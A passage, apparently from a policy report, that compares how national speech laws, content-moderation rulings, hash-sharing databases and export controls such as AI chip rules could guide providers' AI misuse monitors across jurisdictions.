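| AI image that looks like a photograph | Forbidden by statute; constitutionally uncertain unless obscene or showing an identifiable child | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it depicts a real child |
| Drawing of an imaginary child | Forbidden if obscene | Forbidden, even to possess, if pornographic and obscene or grossly offensive | Forbidden to distribute, but not to possess privately | Outside the child-protection law |

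The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The first ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly or partly synthetic material. The second covers sexual or intimate images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, but only if the images are realistic, so cartoonish pictures are excluded.

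The child-abuse ban has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers people who have legal authority for an act that would otherwise be a crime. The European Union gives the examples of police who generate material to investigate crimes and safety testers who check whether a model can be made to produce it. Because the defence comes from national law, a tester could be protected in one member state but risk prosecution in another for the same test.

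The new bans also affect companies that never intended their models to produce such images. A provider that has not taken reasonable precautions may not put a system on the market if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce this material. The regulation's examples of precautions include content filters and "abuse detection mechanisms". EU law thus gives providers a legal reason to run a monitor, as Chinese law does for a much wider range of content.

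### What a table of rules could handle

A table of national laws works best where states forbid different acts and a monitor can recognise the act from the text or image. A monitor using it could block Holocaust denial for a user in Berlin and allow it for one in Boston, or treat a digital gun blueprint differently in Sydney and Houston. Somebody would have to keep the table current, since the EU's rules on intimate images changed only this week. The table also doesn't settle which law to apply when a case involves more than one country. If a user in Boston writes Holocaust denial for a website aimed at Germans, both American and German law are relevant, and courts have disagreed about how far one country's speech law applies in another.

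When states forbid the same act with different exceptions, a table can list the exceptions, but the monitor still has to find out whether they apply. Some are easy to check. A programmer can look up whether an EU member state has authorised live facial recognition, and a police force can upload the judge's approval. It is much harder to verify that a search is "strictly necessary", or that a Canadian hobbyist does not intend to print the gun. A table is meant to avoid case-by-case assessment, but the Bundesnetzagentur advises that applying Article 5 requires it.

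Much AI regulation targets users' behaviour. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of nineteen countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. They found that prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A provider can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but it has to judge users' conduct again with every request. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were binding law, and most came from guidance and strategy documents.

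A table can mislead when states use the same word for different things. A single row for "child sexual abuse material" would show "forbidden" for all four countries above and hide their disagreement about drawings. The table therefore splits that row until each row describes one kind of image. The remaining differences are in which acts each state forbids, and a monitor can look those up.

Rows can be split only if the definitions are precise enough. "National security", "insult" and "damages the country's image" are too vague, and governments also disagree about what "terrorism" means. A language model trained on Thai judgments might predict fairly well whether a court would consider a sentence an insult to the king. But the monitor would then block people based on a prediction of what a judge might decide, and the user in Bangkok would have no ruling to read or challenge.

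## Whose speech law applies: evidence from content moderation

A table of national laws does not show which country's law a monitor should apply when a case involves several countries. Courts have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years in content moderation, the removal or restriction of what people post online. A court that finds a post illegal can order a company to delete it for everyone or to hide it only from users who appear to be in the court's country (geoblocking). A company can refuse to comply if the court cannot enforce the order against it.

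### Finding out where the user is

In 2000, people were selling Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site, which was accessible in France, where displaying such objects is a crime. Two French associations sued, and in May a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo replied that it aimed its service at Americans, that the First Amendment would prevent anyone from enforcing the order in the United States, and that it had no technical way to comply.

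The County Court of Paris rejected these arguments in its November *Interim Court Order* (2000). The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, accepted that the auction site was mainly for Americans, as its language, currency and delivery terms suggested. But Yahoo showed advertising banners in French to visitors who connected from France, so it knew that it was addressing people there. It could also already identify many of them. Gomez held that difficulty enforcing the ruling abroad was not a reason for a French court to decline the case.

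Gomez had asked three experts how many French users Yahoo could recognise from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The French association of access providers told the experts that its members served 87% of people who went online from home, and that about 20% of its members' connections did not look French. That left four-fifths of 87%, or about 70%, which was the experts' estimate. Many of the remaining users were customers of multinational providers such as AOL, whose French users appeared to be in Virginia.

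Two of the experts proposed that Yahoo ask anyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality, which would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that users could lie. He also asked why people all over the world should have to answer a question that only a French order required. Gomez noted that Cerf had accepted the 70% estimate at the hearing, and gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

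The judge also suggested that Yahoo could simply add Nazi symbols to the items it already banned from its auctions, which included human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals, and said this would cost it very little. *UEJF and LICRA v Yahoo! Inc and Yahoo France*, a case summary from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, records that Yahoo amended its auction guidelines to exclude items prohibited by the French code. Sellers in the United States could therefore no longer use the site to sell some items that American law allowed.

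Yahoo meanwhile asked an American court to declare the French order unenforceable, and won in 2001 on First Amendment grounds. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2006, as the Media Coalition, an American free-speech group, notes on its page about the case. The court dismissed Yahoo's suit without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the company.

AI providers can locate their users better than Yahoo could, since many providers also hold phone numbers and payment details. But Cerf's objection about the burden on everyone else still applies, because a provider that wants to treat users in Germany differently has to establish that its other users are not there.

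### Orders that cover the whole world

The best-known worldwide order came from a commercial dispute in Canada. Equustek, a small maker of networking devices in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling Equustek's products and then using Equustek's trade secrets to build a rival one. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling through its websites from an unknown location. Google agreed to hide more than 300 Datalink sites on google.ca, but left them in its results for other countries.

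In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google remove Datalink's sites from its search results worldwide. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to google.ca would have left most of the harm in place, and Canadians could still have found the sites through another version of Google. The British Columbia courts had power over Google because it did business in the province, and the majority held that a court with such power may control a company's conduct anywhere if the order would otherwise be ineffective.

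Google objected that a worldwide order offended comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws. The majority called this objection "theoretical", because Google conceded that most countries would regard selling pirated products as a legal wrong. If obeying the order would make Google break a foreign law, Google could bring evidence and ask for the order to be changed. Equustek did not have to show that the order was lawful in each country.

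The two dissenting judges thought the courts should not have issued the order. In their view, it was effectively permanent and bound a company that had done nothing unlawful. They added that nobody had shown it worked and that Equustek had other remedies.

Google then asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. The court did so in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), relying on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Equustek filed no opposition, and the judge found it unnecessary to consider the First Amendment or comity. The law firm Proskauer thought the dispute could lead to an international confrontation.

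In 2018, Google asked the British Columbia court to lift its order. The court refused because no American law required Google to list Datalink's websites. The American injunction only prevented anyone from enforcing the Canadian order in American courts, so Google could satisfy both courts by leaving the sites out of its results. Canada's stricter rule could therefore affect American users because Canada had power over the company.

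The Canadian reasoning gives stronger support to worldwide blocks on AI misuse when more states agree that the use is wrong. Blocking a ransomware gang's account worldwide would offend few governments' values. The majority expressly distinguished Datalink's sales from speech that raises free-expression concerns, so its argument gives much less support to a worldwide block on the Canadian leaflet about Hong Kong's independence.

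Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the Greens in Austria's parliament, sued Facebook over a user's comment that the Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. According to Computer Weekly, Facebook at first removed the comment only for users in Austria. Austria's supreme court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how far a removal order could reach. In its *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019), the court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, so long as the order respects international law. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the relevant directive set no territorial limit on such orders.

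The ruling also lets a court order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever makes them, and "equivalent" posts whose message is essentially unchanged. But the differences in wording must be so slight that Facebook doesn't have to assess the new post for itself. Facebook and digital rights activists still thought the term "equivalent" was too vague.

The Court of Justice expected automated tools to look for repetitions of content a judge had already found illegal. An AI misuse monitor usually has no earlier ruling to match against, so it makes the kind of independent assessment that the Court wanted to spare Facebook.

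### Orders that stop at the border

Nine days before the Austrian ruling, the same court decided a dispute between Google and the CNIL, France's data protection authority. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the linked pages are lawful. Google removed such links only from the European versions of its search engine. The CNIL demanded removal from every version, rejected Google's later offer to block the links for users in the person's own country, and fined Google €100,000.

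In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that EU legislators had not required links to be removed worldwide, although they were entitled to do so. The court agreed with the CNIL that worldwide removal would protect people fully, because a link opened abroad can still hurt a person at home. But many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or weigh privacy against access to information differently. The EU's privacy regulators also have procedures for reaching joint decisions with one another, but none for reaching them with countries outside the EU.

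Google therefore had to remove the links for all EU member states, but not for the rest of the world. It also had to take measures that would at least "seriously discourage" users in the EU from getting round the block. A national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Together, the two rulings leave the choice largely to national courts, so a European order against a company may or may not apply worldwide.

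Australia's dispute with X was over what a statute meant by "removed". On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harm, ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked the posts for users in Australia. According to *Bishop video*, a commentary from the university UTS, both sides agreed that people in Australia could still watch the video through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be elsewhere. The commissioner wanted the posts hidden from everyone.

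In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary injunction and then refused to extend it. The Online Safety Act treats material as removed once no user in Australia can reach it. Some still could, so Justice Geoffrey Kennett had to decide whether worldwide removal was a "reasonable" step. The Independent reported that he found X's argument that it was unreasonable "powerful", because removal would conflict with comity. It would let the commissioner decide what social media users around the world could see, according to The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. The judge also feared that an unenforceable injunction might bring the courts into disrepute.

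The ruling was interim. It did not decide whether X had obeyed the notice, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* points out, and the commissioner dropped the case in June 2024 before any court could. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* reads the ruling as holding that geoblocking is a reasonable way to remove content, which is a natural reading, but the court made no final decision on that point.

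People could get around blocks limited to one country in both the Canadian and the Australian cases, yet the courts reached opposite results. Nearly every state forbids selling pirated goods, but many let adults watch footage of a real attack. Canada's judges could also expect Google to obey, while Kennett, the Australian judge, had good reason to doubt that X would.

### Companies that refuse

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to foreign services that have a significant number of British users or target the British market. These services must assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and must protect children from some legal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

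Two American forums, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, sued the British regulator Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They argued that the First Amendment protected them and that Ofcom had no authority over American companies without a presence in Britain. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

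Ofcom's position is narrower than the Canadian order. Ofcom says the Act only requires companies to protect users in Britain, so a forum could comply by geoblocking the country. A company that neither protects those users nor blocks them risks a British court order requiring internet providers to block it or payment firms to stop serving it.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that they might break American consumer law if they censored Americans, or weakened their privacy, to satisfy foreign governments. He named the British Act as one source of such pressure. In the Equustek dispute, by contrast, Google could obey Canada without breaking any American rule. If Ferguson is right about the law, an American provider that applies the strictest country's definition of misuse to all its users could be punished at home,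 so geoblocking would be much safer.

### What each choice costs users

Global removal takes away material that is lawful where people live, under a law they had no say in. If the commissioner had won, a Canadian reporter studying how the Sydney attack spread would have lost access to 65 posts because of an Australian statute. Australians would have gained some protection against coming across the video while using a VPN, though most people who use one do so deliberately. More material would also disappear as more states issued such orders, because only material legal in all of them would stay online.

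Geoblocking hides content from users in the country whose law restricts it and leaves it visible elsewhere. That may be acceptable for a stabbing video, but it is worse when the law is repressive. A Thai reader loses access to a post about the monarchy, while the platform keeps both its Thai business and its reputation elsewhere. Platforms can also get a user's location wrong, so a traveller or the employee of a foreign company may get the wrong country's rules.

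When a company refuses an order outright, users at home keep the lawful material along with the illegal, and victims such as Equustek get no help. The state may then block the whole service. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, which had defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. About 20 million Brazilians lost access for more than five weeks, including those who had never seen the disputed accounts. X eventually complied and paid its fines.

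Platforms refuse government requests less often than these disputes suggest. In the first half of 2024, X reported about 73,000 government requests to remove content and acted on about 71% of them, even though its owner, Elon Musk, was publicly attacking government censorship at the time. These totals count requests rather than people, so they don't show how many readers lost access to content that was legal where they lived.

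On this evidence, geoblocking is the best default for content that states disagree about, and global removal is defensible where they agree. But a company needs to know which kind of case it has, and in Canada a court had to decide that.

### How one company's label reaches others

Platforms remove far more material under their own rules than courts examine. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share some results of their moderation of terrorist content through a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and other files.

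Suppose a moderator at one company decides that a video is terrorist propaganda. The company's software computes a hash, a string of characters derived from the video, and adds it to the shared database with a content label. Other members compute hashes of what their own users upload and look for matches. Some hashes change only slightly when someone crops or compresses a picture, so they also catch near-copies. The database contains no videos, and each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

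The members first had to agree on what belonged in the database. Since neither governments nor the companies shared a definition of terrorism, GIFCT started with groups on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. This gave the companies a definition that governments supported, and moderators could check whether a group was listed instead of debating it. But the terrorist groups on the list were overwhelmingly al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Taliban and their allies.

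That gap became obvious on 15 March 2019, when a white supremacist who belonged to no listed group murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload, and shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions. GIFCT then created an emergency procedure for footage filmed by attackers or their accomplices, regardless of their affiliation. Members first used it that October, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

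In 2021 GIFCT widened the database again to include attackers' manifestos and publications that carry a terrorist group's branding. By then its definition depended less on who had made the material and more on what it was. This allows the database to cover material from attackers whom no government has listed as terrorists, but someone has to judge whether a file is a manifesto or a scholar's annotated copy of one.

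GIFCT's members already exercised a lot of judgement. In its 2020 figures, 72% of the hashes carried the label "glorification of terrorist acts", a phrase that reasonable moderators could apply differently. A company that receives such a hash cannot see the original content. It can review its own user's upload once there is a match, but a small firm with no Arabic-speaking reviewers has to judge an Arabic upload mostly by the label. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in 2020 that such arrangements could become "content cartels", in which a few large firms set the limits of speech for the rest with little outside scrutiny.

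No public data show how often a wrong label in GIFCT's database has spread. A mistake at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggests how one could. A reviewer added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to Meta's own bank of forbidden images, and software removed the cartoon wherever people had posted it. Of 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its moderation decisions.

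Automated matching also misses context, because a hash identifies a file but not why someone posted it. The same execution video can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. In 2020, Human Rights Watch found that about 11% of the online material its reports had cited as evidence of abuses, mostly since 2016, had disappeared. In most cases it could not tell who had removed the material or why, so the share lost to automated matching is unknown.

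AI providers that exchange alerts about suspicious accounts would run the same risks. An alert about a banned account is also harder to check than a matching video, because the receiving company may have no content of its own to examine.

### One rule, uneven results

A shared definition does not guarantee equal treatment. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to review what had happened. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

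BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content relative to the number of users, and too little Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so its software scanned for violations in Arabic, while enforcement in Hebrew relied mostly on complaints. Meta had also probably sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. In one case, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a hashtag block list after taking terms from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, where some of the clashes were taking place.

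Meta's definition of dangerous organisations also contributed to the imbalance in how it moderated Palestinians and Israelis. The definition drew heavily on American terrorist designations, which include Hamas. Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians are much more likely than Israelis to mention a designated group in ordinary political talk. Some of the imbalance would therefore have remained even if Meta's classifiers had made no errors. BSR found no intention to discriminate but concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to report on what was happening to them.

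People often translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr". It can honour a suicide bomber, but Arabic speakers also use it for civilians who die in war or in accidents, and as a common name. Meta treated it as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. By Meta's account, the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban. The Board observed that a journalist reporting a listed person's death could have a post removed for using the normal word. It recommended removing posts only when they broke another rule, such as the ban on glorifying attacks, or contained a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a call to take one up, or a reference to an attack Meta had designated as terrorist.

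Meta accepted this in July 2024. It had already agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and it built a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In January 2025 it announced that its software would stop scanning for minor violations and focus on illegal content and serious violations. Terrorism still counted as a serious violation, so Meta still automatically enforces the rules that had most affected Palestinians.

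The Hebrew classifier addressed an imbalance in detection, while the new treatment of "shaheed" changed the definition of a violation. AI misuse monitors can have both problems. A monitor trained mostly on English may miss a scam in Hebrew and flag a condolence message in Arabic. Better training data would help with those errors, but not with the case of a user whose country's ruling party is on a list of banned organizations drawn up elsewhere.

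### From posts to AI assistance

Speech cases are a good guide to AI use when the output is something to read. A provider can vary what its model will write by country, much as Yahoo could have shown its auctions only to some visitors. The provider then applies the law of the reader's country.

Blocking by country works much less well when the output is a tool that someone can use elsewhere. The video of the Sydney attack could harm Australian viewers only if it appeared on a screen in Australia, so blocking it there dealt with most of the problem. But if a user in Houston gets a model to write an intrusion tool, that user can attack a hospital in Sydney even if the provider blocks every Australian account. The harm to Australia depends on where the tool is used, which the provider may never find out. Even text can cross borders this way, like the Holocaust denial written in Boston for German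 readers.

AI conversations also differ from public posts because they normally have no audience. Anyone who saw the comment about Glawischnig-Piesczek could report it, and she could take a copy to court. The future victim of a phishing email does not know that somebody is drafting it, so the provider's monitor may be the only thing that can catch it in time. That is a reason to let monitors act before any court has ruled. Privacy also makes monitors' mistakes harder for outsiders to notice, because refusing a request removes nothing from a public page.

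The remedy also changes, because a platform can restore a post and a search engine can relist a site, but nobody can recall a working exploit once the user has copied it. Waiting for a judge, as Google did in Canada, is riskier when the product is a tool.

American providers may also have less legal protection than Google had in California. Section 230 helped Google because Datalink had provided the content of the websites. A model composes its own answers, so its provider would find it much harder to argue that somebody else provided them. If courts decide that Section 230 does not cover a model's output, an American company resisting a foreign order about that output would have to rely on the First Amendment and comity, which the California judge did not rule on.

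## Same tool, different user: evidence from export controls

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They rarely ban a dual-use item outright. Whether a sale can go ahead depends on the destination, the end use (what the buyer will do with the item) and the end user (who will finally have it).

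### A licensing decision, step by step

In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps made by PerkinElmer in Massachusetts. Hospitals use these fast high-voltage switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons. Karni's paperwork listed a hospital in Soweto.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the American rules. Under the text reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 736.2*, an exporter's duties depend on facts such as the item's classification, destination, end user and end use.

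The exporter starts by classifying the item. The Commerce Control List describes items by technical measurements, which for a spark gap include how quickly it switches and how much current it carries. Exporters may classify items without help, but BIS holds them responsible for getting it right.

The next check is the destination country. Each entry on the list gives a reason for control, such as nuclear proliferation, and a chart shows where exports need a licence for that reason. Spark gaps needed a licence for export to Pakistan but not to South Africa.

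The exporter then checks the user and the use. A sale may need a licence if the buyer is on a government list or is working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even when the buyer's neighbours can buy the same item freely. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains that these rules can apply even to items not on the control list. For example, an ordinary pump may need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a nerve gas plant.

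Warning signs are the fourth step. A hospital would normally order about half a dozen spark gaps, so 200 was odd. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* calls such signs "red flags", and its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. If there are, the exporter must inquire, and should drop the sale or report the facts to BIS if the answers don't explain the red flags. Companies also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the end use.

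Finally, the exporter has to act on what it knows and what the government tells it. It may not go ahead with an export if it knows a violation is about to occur, and BIS can inform it that a particular export needs a licence. In Karni's case, an anonymous source told American officials that the switches were really for Pakistan. Agents had PerkinElmer disable the first 66 before shipping them, then tracked them through South Africa to Islamabad. Karni pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

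This order would have gone through on the basis of the item and the stated country. The quantity made it suspicious, but it took a tip to establish where the spark gaps were going. An AI monitor that has only the request is much like an exporter who has classified the spark gaps and checked nothing else.

### The "intrusion software" episode

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items, which each member then puts into its own law. Researchers had found FinFisher, a European spyware product, aimed at activists from Bahrain, and some members wanted licensing officers to see such sales beforehand. In December 2013 the group added controls on tools for "intrusion software".

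The technical definition of intrusion software covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path to run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so the rules did not catch people who crossed a border with an infected laptop.

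Security researchers objected that this described their own work. To prove that a browser is insecure, a researcher often has to use the flaw to make it run instructions from outside. Explaining the method to a foreign manufacturer could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that sell testing tools had a similar problem, because a good test imitates an attack, including the attempt to avoid detection.

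BIS published its version in May 2015. It proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for items that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google wrote that it might need tens of thousands of licences. One reason was the "deemed export" rule, under which American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even within the same office. BIS withdrew the proposal that summer, and in 2016 the American government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

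Other members had already adopted the definition. In 2015 HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's export rules were difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest win prizes for exploits, which manufacturers then use to fix their products. Italy's controls covered Hacking Team, the sort of spyware company the drafters had in mind, but Italy gave it a broad export licence. Documents stolen from the company in July 2015 showed that it had sold to Sudan and Ethiopia, and Italy revoked the licence the following year.

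In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the software controls but kept the basic definition of intrusion software. Under the exemption, a researcher can explain an exploit to the company that will repair the flaw, but may need a licence to explain the same exploit to a broker who will sell it.

The United States adopted the revised controls in 2021, with an exception for many cybersecurity exports. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's authorisation. The American rule therefore came to depend on whether the user has legitimate authority, which no description of the software could capture. A classifier that recognises exploit code perfectly would still repeat the 2013 mistake of judging the software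 alone. Providers try to avoid this mistake with verified-access programmes for security workers.

### A rule about likely repression

The European Union's 2021 export regulation combines a description of the item with a test of what the buyer will do. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these are on the EU's control list and need a licence anyway. Article 5 covers the unlisted ones.

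Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence if the national authority informs it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one where the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The same phone-analysis software might therefore be exported without a licence to a police force that works under judges' warrants, but need one for a security service that jails journalists.

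The rule addressed a gap in the control list. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that a French company had supplied facial recognition equipment to police in Shanghai. Such equipment was not on the list, so the sale needed no licence. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, facial recognition may count as a cyber-surveillance item if it can analyse stored video. A general-purpose language model probably would not count, even if police used it to sort intercepted messages, because its maker did not specially design it for covert surveillance.

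States keep most licensing decisions confidential, so there is little evidence of how they apply human rights tests to these exports. A group of European newspapers found in 2017 that member states had approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology in the preceding few years and refused 14. Those decisions predate the new regulation, and the ratio alone doesn't prove that states were lax, since companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. But in November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar, a country with a record of repression. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2023 that enforcement in some member states was weak.

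A licensing officer applying Article 5 has to predict how a foreign government will behave, and the officer's own government may have commercial or diplomatic reasons to be optimistic. Basing the definition on likely use instead of technology spared more defenders, but it made the outcome depend on which state judged that use.

### American rules on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, as part of a planned worldwide licensing system. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on sales to China, deciding to review licence applications for some chips case by case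 instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally abolished most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. It also addressed a gap in the shipping rules, which don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country without importing any.

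The seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

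Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company to train a weather model. This rule applies if the company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, but not if it is in Seoul, even if the model is the same. Data centres already serving Chinese-owned companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can receive without one.

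BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, a separate ownership test, applied the restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least half owned by them. The government suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China.

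### China's controls beyond its borders

China has built a similar system around rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) would require companies outside China to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. A German motor component worth €1,000 could need a permit because it contained €1 of Chinese dysprosium.

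Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* traces the design of China's rule to American rules, which also claim power over foreign-made goods with American content, though usually only when that content is at least 25%. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) reports the ministry's explanation that foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users.

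Under the notice, the ministry would consider both the user and the use. It would normally refuse exports to foreign military users, listed companies and subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, as well as any export that might improve "potential military capabilities". It would review exports for research on AI with potential military uses case by case. The two governments use much the same test, but American officials would regard a Pentagon laboratory as a legitimate user of AI and a Chinese army laboratory as a dangerous one, while the Chinese notice is meant to keep technology from foreign militaries, including America's.

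Most of the Chinese measures are also on hold. China paused the October 2025 rules after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause lasts until 10 January 2027. The pause does not cover the narrower rare earth controls of April 2025.

China has also suspended its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, but exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that a near-total ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times'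 *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

A sale that is lawful this week could therefore become unlawful in January even if the product, the buyer and the buyer's use of it stay the same. If an AI provider copied either government's ownership rules into its monitor, those rules would reflect the state of a trade negotiation as well as a judgement about danger.

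### How often anyone checks

A licence may depend on the buyer's promise about how it will use the item, and officials can visit to see whether the item is where it should be. BIS completed more than 1,500 of these end-use checks in the 2023 financial year, a record at the time. It was handling roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, and many other exports need no licence, so most buyers never receive a visit.

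Diversion, the passing of goods to a forbidden user or country, is hard to measure because smugglers hide it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months of 2025 despite the controls. These figures are rough, but even 10,000 chips would fill a dozen data centres of the size that now triggers the American rule.

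False paperwork is a common method. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and the shipping documents described the goods as ordinary computer parts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled another diversion investigation involving Nvidia.

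The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to have a trusted server exchange signed messages with the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. This method could show that a chip had moved from Johor to Shanghai, but not who was renting a chip that had stayed in Johor, which is why the November rule depends on who owns the customer.

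### Access bans by AI providers

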